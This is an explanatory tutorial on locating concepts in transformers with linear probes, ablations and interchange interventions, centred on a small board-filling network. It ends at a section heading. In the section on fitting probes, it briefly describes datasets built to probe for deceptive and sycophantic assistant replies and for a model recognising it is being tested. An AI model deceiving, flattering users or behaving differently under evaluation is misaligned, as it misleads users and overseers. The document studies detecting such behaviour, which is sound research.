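# Locating concepts in transformers with linear probes and causal interventions

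## What it means to locate a concept in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It turns a text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Locating a concept in a transformer means finding which of the intermediate numbers carry a piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and establishing whether the network's output depends on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. This definition allows for concepts that have no name in any human language, but the methods described here don't find those because they start from examples that people have labelled.

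Researchers look for a concept in a transformer in two ways. They train a small classifier to predict the concept from the model's activations, or they edit the activations and observe how the output changes. Papers report both kinds of result as "the model represents X", which causes much of the confusion in the literature.

### Tokens, activations and one block

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later sublayer adds its output. The network's activations are all the numbers it computes on a particular input. They change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

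A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. With x for the residual stream at one position as it enters the block, the computation is:

y = x + Attn(LN(x))

z = y + MLP(LN(y))

LN is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. Attn brings in information from other positions (so it takes their vectors as input too, which the equation leaves out). The MLP works on each position separately:

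MLP(u) = W_out g(W_in u)

The matrix W_in expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function g then acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out brings the result back to the original length. The output z becomes the next block's input x, and after the last block a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

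Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all the sublayer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and notes that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A probe can therefore find information that no later layer uses.

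The named points at which an experimenter can read or edit activations are the stages:

| Stage | In the equations | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Block input | x | d |
| Attention output | Attn(LN(x)) | d |
| Residual stream after attention | y | d |
| MLP input | LN(y) | d |
| MLP hidden layer | g(W_in LN(y)) | usually 4d |
| MLP output | MLP(LN(y)) | d |
| Block output | z | d |

Editing y changes both the MLP's input and the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, while editing LN(y) changes only the MLP's input.

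These equations don't fit every model. Early transformers normalised the output of each sublayer, and normalising the input became common later (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both read x, so an edit to the MLP input in these models changes a vector that doesn't yet include the attention output of that block.

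### Units, directions and the choice of axes

In an activation vector with two numbers, h = (3, 1), each coordinate is a unit, so the first unit has the value 3. A unit in the hidden layer of an MLP is called a neuron. A direction is a vector of length one, such as w = (0.6, 0.8), and the amount of h along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. This direction combines both units. Several directions span a subspace, which a concept with more than two values generally needs. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) takes C − 1 directions from a probe that separates C classes.

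Whether it makes sense to look at single units depends on the stage. A stage has a privileged basis if something about the architecture encourages concepts to line up with individual coordinates. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Every sublayer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into each of those matrices, and get a network that computes the same function with different coordinates. (The scaling constants in LN interfere with this slightly, but one can fold them into the matrix that follows.) A concept that was on coordinate 512 before the rotation would be spread over hundreds of coordinates afterwards, with no change in the network's behaviour.

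This argument doesn't apply to MLP neurons because of the pointwise function g. For example, ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and the reverse rotation returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes of the hidden layer matter to the computation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for searching among MLP neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates.

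A privileged basis makes a neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own but doesn't guarantee it. The same study found many neurons in early layers that each respond to many unrelated phrases. It attributes this to superposition, in which features share neurons because the network has to store more features than it has neurons.

Trained residual streams do have special coordinates, contrary to what the theory predicts. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. These remained even with a version of layer normalisation that treats all directions alike. The network does not need them, since models trained with random rotations between the stream and the sublayers performed just as well. The paper tentatively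 attributes them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one rotates the parameters, trains the model, and rotates them back. Plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam ends at a different one. A coordinate's extreme values may therefore come from the optimiser, so on their own they are weak evidence that the coordinate represents a concept.

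### Probe, ablation, interchange intervention

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from frozen activations. Suppose the activation h = (3, 1) comes from a sentence with a plural subject, and training has produced the weights (1, 0) and the bias −2. The probe's score is (1 × 3) + (0 × 1) − 2 = 1, which is above zero, so it predicts "plural".

An **ablation** removes a unit, a direction or a whole component and lets the rest of the network run. Setting the first unit to zero turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) means subtracting 2.6 times that direction, which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The experimenter can also use a mean, or a value from another input, in place of zero. The resulting output is then compared with that of the untouched run.

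An **interchange intervention** replaces part of a model's activation on one input, the base, with the same part of its activation on another, the source. If a two-unit activation is (3, 1) for a base sentence with a plural subject and (−2, 5) for a source sentence with a singular subject, swapping in the first unit from the source gives (−2, 1). The experimenter then checks whether the model continues the base sentence with "is", as it would the source, instead of "are".

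Probes are the oldest of these tools in the study of language models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to work from 2015 on word embeddings. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without influencing the model. They found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the information must have become easier for a linear classifier to extract. A linear probe that fails may therefore have missed a concept that is present in some other form.

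Belinkov's 2022 review collected the existing objections to probing. The main one is that the experimenter trains the probe on the model's activations in a separate step, for a separate task, so the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the probe found.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced interchange interventions in response to the same worry. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then gave them the formal theory that most later work builds on.

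### Three claims inside "the model represents X"

The sentence "the model represents the number of the subject" can mean three things, each stronger than the one before and each needing its own evidence. The first is that the number can be decoded from the activations at some stage. The second is that the model causally uses those activations. The third is that the activations stand for the number in the model's computation, so that swapping them changes the output in the way a change of number would.

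Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates information, which is activity that correlates with upstream states of the world, from use, which is the role that activity plays downstream. The paper treats probing's reliance on information as a general problem for the method.

**Decodability** requires a probe that predicts the concept from activations it was not trained on, and does so better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Even then, the probe may be detecting something else that varies with the concept in the data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. Training data with only people's names doesn't separate "is a politician" from "has to do with politics", and data with politicians' names and random words doesn't separate it from "is a person".

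A probe can correctly find a concept in a model's hidden values even when that concept has no effect on the model's output. Geiger and colleagues prove this in their 2021 paper with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first hidden value recovers i + j perfectly on every input, but because that value's output weight is 0, replacing it with 0 or 900 leaves the output at 6.

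To establish **causal use**, the experimenter has to edit the representation, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output changes. The output should change more than it does after an arbitrary edit of the same size, because almost any edit will affect the output if it is large enough. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path.

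Even a clear effect on the output doesn't show what a representation encodes. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a second toy network, which adds four numbers by first computing the sum of each pair as a hidden value. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both sums are 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring how much each part contributes, gives both hidden values a score of 7, and ablating either one lowers the output by 7. Neither result shows which hidden value holds which pair's sum, but copying in hidden values from a run on a different input does. When that input is (1, 1, 5, 2), which differs only in the first pair, copying the first hidden value changes the output to 9, and copying the second leaves it at 14.

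To show that a location **means X to the model**, an experimenter needs an interchange intervention and a prediction made beforehand. Suppose a network that sums three numbers is thought to compute x + y first and store the result at some location L. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the contents of L from the source run into the base run must give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 8 would show that the network uses L, but would count against the hypothesis that L stores x + y. Fully establishing the hypothesis requires the prediction to hold for every pair of base and source inputs.

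The swap is also relevant to a philosophical dispute about what counts as a representation. Harding proposed in 2023 that a representation must meet criteria for information, use and misrepresentation, reasoning that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria close to the first two but rejects the third, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a task. Whichever view is right, an interchange intervention deliberately creates a misrepresentation. After the swap in the earlier example, the sentence has a plural subject but the activation has the value for a singular one, and the verb shows which of the two the model uses.

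In a real transformer, the gap between the first claim and the third can be wide. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 88% accuracy on a hard test set. They looked for the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences, including any adjective but not quantifiers such as "no" or "every" (for example, the relation between "odd idea" and "idea"). Probes could detect this relation at nearly every layer and token position they tried, and correcting for what a probe can memorise made no qualitative difference. They then took 1,000 examples and ran a swap for each of the million ordered pairs. They concentrated on pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed answer, because a location with no effect on the answer would pass any test where the answer should stay the same.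 Only a few locations passed. The best was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase, and even there the predictions held across only a subset of the examples.

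## The whole procedure, worked on a small transformer

In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) used linear probes and interchange interventions to look for a concept in a transformer small enough to examine at every stage. The transformer fills in hidden cells on a board, and the concept is which object a cell belongs to. Their probes found this concept almost everywhere in the network, but swapping it changed the output far more at some stages than at others. They spend much of the paper explaining that difference and checking that the swaps moved the concept, not something that varies with it.

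### The task and the network

A board is a grid of 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 cells, with one token in each. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, with ten for backgrounds, ten for objects, and an "unknown" token that covers masked cells. Before training, Ferry and colleagues built ten objects, each a 3 × 3 square of object tokens drawn at random with replacement, so the same token can appear in several objects. They also built five composite objects, each made of four simple ones in a 2 × 2 arrangement. They filled each board with one background token, placed one or more objects at random, and masked some of the cells. The network has to predict the token under each mask, and it never receives labels for the objects.

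Suppose the mask covers the centre of object A. If some activations indicate that the object is A, and others that the masked cell is its centre, together they determine the missing token. But the network could also have learned to map the neighbouring tokens directly to the answer, with no intermediate step that represents "object A". Good performance on the task doesn't show which of these the network learned.

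The network has three blocks with two attention heads each, a residual stream of 64 coordinates, and 128 neurons in each MLP. As in BERT, every cell can attend to every other. The main departure from a standard transformer is that positions stay out of the residual stream. Each cell has a separate vector p of 32 numbers for its place on the board, and every sublayer receives it alongside the stream:

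y = x + Attn([LN(x), p])

z = y + MLP([LN(y), p])

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. Ferry and colleagues chose this design to keep information about position separate from the concepts they were looking for. When they compared network sizes, networks with these dimensions completely reconstructed all one-object boards and 91% of two-object boards (medians over at least three runs).

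The paper examines twelve stages, four in each of three blocks: the attention output (attn_update), the MLP input (mlp_in), the MLP output (mlp_update) and the block output (z_attn_mlp). Its labels use the prefixes b0, b1 and b2 for the three blocks, so b2_mlp_in is the MLP input of the last block, where the most detailed results come from.

Ferry and colleagues describe mlp_in only as the input of the MLP sublayer, both in the text and in the caption of the supplementary diagram of the stages, so an edit there could change y or only LN(y), the copy passed to the MLP. In the last block, no attention sublayer follows mlp_in, so the prediction for a cell depends only on y and p at that cell. If the experimenter replaces all 64 coordinates of y with those from a board with object B, the network will always predict what it would have predicted for B. If the edit changes only LN(y), the original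 y still contributes to the block output, and the prediction may not change. Anyone repeating the experiment should choose one of the two and report it.

### What the probes found

Objects share tokens, so the token in a cell doesn't determine which object the cell belongs to. A probe on the initial embeddings therefore cannot do well, and the network has to bring in information from neighbouring cells. Attention in the first block already does this. From its output onward, linear probes on unmasked cells identified the object with near-perfect accuracy in all three runs that the paper plots.

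Two further tests examined what these probes had learned. For the first, Ferry and colleagues trained a network on "fuzzy" objects, which come in two versions that differ in some of their tokens. They trained the probe on one version of each object and tested it on the other. The probe made no errors at the attention outputs of the second and third blocks, so it wasn't relying on tokens peculiar to one version there. The second test used masked cells, which matter more because the network's predictions are about them. They trained probes on unmasked cells from 1,000 boards with a quarter of the tokens masked, then applied them to the masked cells. These probes did better in later blocks and reached perfect accuracy at some of the attention outputs, so masked and unmasked cells of the same object share a representation there.

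Probe accuracy was almost flat across the network, but the similarity between activations changed. Ferry and colleagues compared the activations of different tokens in the same object with those of the same token in different objects, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) on the ten most informative units. At the attention outputs, and most clearly at the last one, different tokens from the same object had become more alike, while identical tokens from different objects had become less alike. They therefore suspected that the network uses only some of the representations that a probe can read, and they had to edit the representations to find out which.

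### Swapping the highest-ranked units

The experiment needs two boards with the same layout. One has object A and the other has object B in the same place, with the same cell masked. Call the tokens under the two masks t_A and t_B. For each stage, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to distinguish cells of A from cells of B, and rank the 64 units by the absolute value of their weights. The sign shows only which of the two objects a unit favours. (Ferry and colleagues also ranked units by mutual information, one of several alternatives to probe weights.)
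2. Run the network on both boards and record the activations at the masked cell, z_A and z_B.
3. Run it on the first board again, stop at the chosen stage, and replace the n highest-ranked coordinates of z_A with those of z_B.
4. Let the rest of the network run and record the probability it gives to t_B.
5. Repeat for each n, and do the same with random sets of n units.

They also made the reverse swap, from A into B. If the units carry object membership and the network uses it, the two predictions should switch. Such a switch would be stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because only a few edits will produce one particular wrong token. Pairs of objects with the same token under the mask can't test the hypothesis, because it predicts no change for them.

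An invented example with four units shows how the comparison works. Let z_A = (2, 0.5, −1, 0.3) and z_B = (−2, 0.1, 1, 0.4), and let the probe's weights be (0.9, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05). The ranking is then units 1, 3, 2, 4, and replacing z_A's values at the top two units with z_B's gives (−2, 0.5, 1, 0.3).

Suppose the log-odds of t_B are −4 before any swap, swapping unit 1 adds 5, swapping unit 3 adds 3, and swapping unit 2 or 4 has no effect. Log-odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the starting probability is 0.02. Swapping unit 1 alone raises it to 0.73, and swapping unit 3 alone raises it to 0.27. The random baseline for n = 1 is the average over the four units, (0.73 + 0.02 + 0.27 + 0.02)/4 = 0.26. The baselines for n = 2 and n = 3 are averages over all six pairs and all four triples, respectively. For comparison, the last column uses the ranking for a different concept,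 3, 2, 1, 4.

| Units swapped (n) | Ranked by object | Random average | Ranked by another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Ferry and colleagues summarize each such plot with one number, Δ, the signed area between the curve for ranked units and the curve for random ones. If straight lines join the points and the gaps at both ends are zero, the area is the sum of the gaps in between. For the object ranking it is 0.47 + 0.48 + 0.24, or about 1.2. For the other ranking it is 0.01 − 0.23 + 0.24 = 0.02. A positive Δ is evidence that the top-ranked units matter more than most, and a Δ near zero means that the ranking was no better overall than choosing at random.

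Δ can also be near zero when a curve runs first below the baseline and then above it, as the second one does here, so it helps to plot the curves as well. The area grows with the number of units, so values from networks of different widths are comparable only after dividing by the width.

At the MLP input of the last block, swapping the top 10 to 20 of the 64 units was enough to make the real network predict t_B. Random sets needed about 40 units on average. Random sets would be expected to work eventually, because a random 40 of the 64 units include, on average, between 6 and 13 of the top 10 to 20. If the edit replaces y, every curve at this stage must also end at the prediction for B once all 64 units have been swapped. The evidence is therefore how much earlier the ranked curve rises than the random one.

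This baseline matches the number of units swapped but not the size of the change. Units with large probe weights may also be units on which z_A and z_B differ a lot, so swapping them could move the activation further than swapping the same number of random units. A stricter comparison would also match the distance moved.

### The object or the missing token

The two recorded activations differ in more than object membership. By the last block, the network may already have computed the missing token, in which case z_B contains information about t_B itself. Copying z_B across would then make the network predict t_B even if object membership played no causal part and was only correlated with token identity.

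To test this, Ferry and colleagues repeated the swap at the same stage with units ranked by how well they encode token identity. Both versions copy values from the same z_B and differ only in the order of the units. The units that best encode token identity had a much weaker effect than those copied first in the original version, although they should have been the most effective if information about the token were driving the change.

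A weak effect could also mean that the token ranking was bad, but the comparison across stages is evidence against this. Swaps aimed at token identity had little effect around the last attention sublayer but became critical after the last MLP, just before the network makes its prediction, so the ranking did find important units at that later stage. The effects of swaps based on the two rankings peak at different stages, as one would expect if the last MLP converts "this cell is in object B" into a particular token.

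Whichever stage is chosen, a rival ranking cannot fully separate the two properties if the network encodes them on the same units. Swapping the best units for object membership then also carries over some information about the token. Ferry and colleagues therefore replaced z_B as the source of the swap with a prototype of object B, the average activation over a large collection of its cells. An average over all parts of the object cannot indicate which of the nine tokens is missing. If values from the prototype still make the network predict t_B, the network must be combining "object B" with information about position from the units that the experimenter left alone.

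The prototype swaps were slightly less effective, but the pattern across stages remained the same. (In the figure with these results, the text identifies the prototype swaps with the dotted orange curves, whereas the caption assigns green to prototypes and dotted lines to edits of whole objects. The caption's key makes more sense of the plot.)

This explanation requires the network to represent a cell's position within its object separately from the object's identity. Ferry and colleagues checked this with probes at the last MLP input. A probe for object membership, trained on cells from all but one position within an object, made no errors on cells from the remaining position. Probes for position were more than 80% accurate on objects missing from their training data. Swapping the position representation also had strong effects at this stage, so the object's identity and the cell's position,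 which together determine the missing token, are both present and in use there.

### Results across the twelve stages

Ferry and colleagues ran many such swaps at each stage and compared the distributions of Δ. The values were highest at the attention output and the MLP input of the last block. They were lower at the last block's output, even though a complete swap there always changes the prediction. A lower Δ means ranking units by object membership has less advantage over choosing them at random, which fits the idea that the network has by then turned membership into a token. Three further runs gave similar results.

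In the first two blocks, the probes had read object membership almost perfectly, but swapping it at a single cell had a much smaller effect. These early representations may be by-products that the network doesn't use. Or the network may use them, but the edit doesn't last, because the object's other eight cells still indicate A and attention in later blocks can bring that information back to the edited cell.

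To decide between these explanations, Ferry and colleagues edited all the object's cells at once. This made the swap considerably more effective at early stages. It made no difference where no attention sublayer followed, because cells affect one another only through attention. The early representations are therefore causally used. An experimenter who had edited only the masked cell would have wrongly concluded that the concept first matters in the last block.

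They interpret the result as self-healing, the network's ability to correct corrupted activations, which other researchers have also reported in language models. The whole-object edits don't quite establish this. Attention in the later blocks may copy object membership from neighbouring cells into the masked one on every board, edited or not. The normal computation would then overwrite the edit without responding to the damage. Comparing the later attention outputs with and without the edit would help distinguish the two explanations. If the network responds to damage, those outputs should shift to compensate.

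### A basis built by repeated probing

The swaps up to this point exchange whole units. If the network stores object membership along a direction that combines many of them, a unit-based swap has to exchange many coordinates to move the activation a short way along that direction, and it carries along whatever else those coordinates encode. Ferry and colleagues therefore built a new set of axes for each pair of objects, in four steps:

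1. Collect activations from cells of A and cells of B.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish them, and take its weight vector as the first axis.
3. Remove that axis from every activation by projecting onto the null space of the classifier, which is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until there are as many axes as units.

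The third step replaces each activation z with z − (z · w)w, where w is the weight vector scaled to length one. This removes the component along w, so the next classifier can use only the components that remain. The 64 resulting axes are at right angles to one another, so switching to them rotates the original coordinates, possibly with a reflection. Ferry and colleagues call the coordinates along the new axes features, and they rank and swap them just as they did the units.

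To swap the feature along w, one moves z_A along w until its component there matches that of z_B:

z_A* = z_A + [(z_B − z_A) · w]w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), z_A = (3, 1) and z_B = (−2, −1). The components along w are 2.6 and −2.0, so the swap moves z_A by −4.6 along w, to (0.24, −2.68). This changes both units, although the experimenter swapped only one feature. The component at right angles to w, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at 1.8.

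At the last MLP input, exchanging a single feature in the new basis raised the probability of t_B to at least 0.5 in most of the cases where the swap worked at all. With units, it took 18 swaps on average. This average covers only cases in which both methods reached 0.5 in fewer than 30 swaps. Because it excludes cases where units needed more, it probably understates the advantage of the new basis. It also doesn't show how often both methods failed.

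Swapping one feature instead of 18 units gives the experimenter fewer numbers to choose, but it doesn't necessarily change less of the activation. A swap along one direction usually alters all 64 units a little. The advantage is that everything at right angles to that direction stays the same, which should reduce side effects.

The random baseline also changes in the new basis. If the first feature alone is sufficient and the others do nothing, a random set of n features succeeds only when it includes the first, which happens with probability n/64. The baseline then rises linearly with n, while the ranked curve jumps at n = 1. A Δ from the new basis is therefore not directly comparable with one from the original units.

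### How much to trust the later axes

Ferry and colleagues adapted this method from iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word embeddings. *Null It Out* uses the same loop of training and projecting, but it stops when a linear classifier can no longer predict the property, and it discards the axes found. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network could still recover gender 85% of the time, so a property can remain in the embeddings after every linear trace of it has been removed.

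Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that this loop can damage much more than its target. They removed grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing 779 directions associated with dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to other words) lowered accuracy from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the first result isn't evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Random directions also did more damage for one of the two other properties they tested. When they instead took the directions from differences between class averages, they needed to remove only 41. This lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%, so the effect of the labels was now visible.

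The later rounds may find little that is specific to the concept. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the loop with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. On gendered word embeddings, one such projection removed the information a linear classifier could use, while the loop needed 10 to 15 rounds to do so. Random projections applied after the first ones reproduced the loop's remaining effects. The classifier is part of the reason. A support vector machine, the type that Ravfogel and colleagues used, sets its boundary by the examples closest to it, so projecting out its weights can leave most of the two classes apart. The single projection takes every example into account because it makes the two class means equal.

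Ferry and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they replace components rather than remove them, and their main result depends on one axis. In their survey, Barez and colleagues likewise say that removing information tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while patching in the information that the probe identified tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The order of the lower-ranked features may still be close to arbitrary, and a result that needed twenty of them would be hard to interpret. It is also useful to try swapping along the difference between the two class means. If that works as well as swapping along the loop's first axis, the result doesn't depend on how the classifier was fitted.

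### Following the concept into larger objects

Ferry and colleagues also used one-feature edits to trace how the network identifies composite objects from simple ones. For this, they trained networks on boards where the mask sometimes covered an entire simple object, which the network could fill in only by recognising the composite it belonged to. Networks trained only on scattered masks did not develop linearly separable representations of composites.

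In the cells of a fully masked part, probes could read the composite from the second block's attention output onward. Swapping it at that stage for a prototype of another composite made the network fill in the part that the other composite would have had there. At later stages the probes still succeeded, but swaps had little or no effect. Because the swaps edited all the cells of the masked part at once, overwriting from within that part is a less likely explanation for their failure here.

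The experimenters then edited simple-object membership in the unmasked cells at the previous stage. Probes could still recover token identity after the edit, but a probe for the composite failed downstream, which suggests that the network builds its representation of the composite from those of the parts. The composite probe still worked when they replaced each unmasked cell with the prototype of its own object, but failed when they used prototypes of the wrong objects.

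These last experiments measured a probe's accuracy, not the network's prediction. A probe trained on unedited activations can fail just because the edited ones differ from its training data, so the failure after the first edit is weaker evidence than the success with prototypes. On the reverse path, from the composite back to its parts, edits to the composite disrupted the later representations of the parts in all four runs, while one-feature edits along random directions did little harm.

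Ferry and colleagues themselves describe the combination of probes and edits as "challenging and inexact". As an alternative, they designed a network with a bottleneck: it must summarise each board as a sequence of up to 16 symbols from a learned vocabulary of 128, then reconstruct the board from that sequence. Particular symbols came to correspond to particular backgrounds and objects. The researchers used these symbols to compose sequences for more than 4,000 boards, and the network produced the intended board in most cases. The bottleneck makes concepts easier to find, but only in a network trained with it from the start.

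### Limits of the experiment

The network is tiny, and the data is much simpler than natural images or text. Ferry and colleagues created the objects, so they knew in advance which concepts could exist, had a correct label for every cell, and could produce pairs of boards that differed only in the object. With natural data, finding such pairs is often the hardest part of the experiment. Their network also receives position separately at every sublayer. In an ordinary transformer, position would share the residual stream with object membership and could interfere with the ranking and the swap.

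The paper reports several results without data, including the finding that object representations develop even when training contains no composites, and half of the runs behind the claim about unpacking composites into parts. The figures of 10 to 20 ranked units and 40 random ones come from two swaps that the paper plots in detail. The distributions of Δ cover many more cases, so they are better evidence that the effect is general within this network.

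Larger models show signs of related representations. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the image patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object in vision transformers trained without labels. Like the cosine comparison on the boards, this finding is about similarity and doesn't show that the models use the grouping. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) reports evidence that vision transformers can process a scene in two stages, first representing the individual objects and then comparing them, and that a failure at either stage can keep a model from learning a solution that generalises. Neither result shows whether one direction would be enough to swap an object in such a model, or how many units it would take.

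## Fitting a linear probe and checking what it has read

Text rarely comes in pairs as closely matched as Ferry and colleagues' boards. To probe a language model for a concept, an experimenter has to write or collect examples, decide which token and layer to read, divide the examples into training and test sets, fit the probe, and check what it detects. A mistake at any step can let a probe score highly without detecting the concept.

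### Examples that break the obvious correlates

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, using the activations of LLaMA-2 models on statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The truth of these statements correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives them, so a probe could succeed by reading probability instead of truth.

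Marks and Tegmark therefore added the negation of every statement. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the statement false. Across the negated statements, the correlation between truth and probability is −0.63. A probe that relies on probability gets one of the two sets backwards, so training on both discourages it from doing so. Probes trained on both sets were more accurate on other datasets, mainly because they classified other negated statements more accurately.

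They also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes separated true from false statements well on some datasets where truth and probability are correlated, but did worse than chance on some where they diverge. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

When a concept concerns a model's behaviour, the prompt often contains the label, and the probe must not see it. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs of examples in which the system prompt calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. In both versions, the assistant then begins the same true fact, which is cut off five words before the end. The probe reads only the tokens of this unfinished fact. For sycophancy,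 their examples show an assistant that either agrees with a user's false claim or states the truth. A probe could learn to detect agreement instead of sycophancy, so in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples the assistant agrees with a user who is right.

### Choosing the token and the layer

In most language models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so no activation before "Canada" can encode whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token's activations to probe. They swapped the residual stream between a true and a false prompt, one position and layer at a time, and recorded which swaps changed the model's judgement. One group of effective swaps was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They used the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped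 statements by the word itself, for example all those ending in "China".

Whether a probe works can depend on the position it reads. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) evaluates probes for signs that a model recognises a test. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks when it read a position just before the model's reasoning, and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. Further into the reasoning, the AUC of every probe fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks.

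If the concept belongs to a longer passage, the experimenter can average the probe's scores over its tokens or train a small attention layer to weight them. Leaving out the chat template's fixed tokens helps. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for high-stakes situations, these made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the average. Tokenisation errors can matter as much. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe on Mistral-7B that scored no better than chance when the software inserted the start-of-text token twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

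The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each one and compare the probes' scores on validation data, which must be separate from the final test set. This fails if the target has too few distinct values. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the activations had 4,096 coordinates and the target only 26 values, so the probe fitted perfectly at every layer and its fit couldn't be used to choose between them.

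### Splitting by context

A random split puts examples that closely resemble the training examples into the test set. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* demonstrates the problem with contrast pairs, whose two members are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split put one member in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test member its partner's label, and accuracy at layer 8 fell to 0.244, well below chance. Keeping both members on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

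More often, the leak raises the score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model answers questions about scientists correctly. A small neural network trained on Llama's activations reached an AUC of 0.904 with a random split, but 0.765 when all questions about the same person were kept on one side of the split. Another method's AUC hardly changed (0.917 with the random split and 0.908 with the split by person), so most of the difference between the two methods appeared only when the data were split by person.

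The experimenter should therefore assign whole groups to training or testing, keeping together all examples that share a person, source text or template. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) groups sentences by the context they fill, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, and keeps both members of each pair in the same set. The experimenter should also search for exact duplicates. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control that should have been uninformative gave an AUC close to 1.0 because identical activation vectors were in both the training and test sets. Confidence intervals should be calculated with the same grouping. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of answers, since answers to the same question are not independent.

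### Three ways to fit the probe

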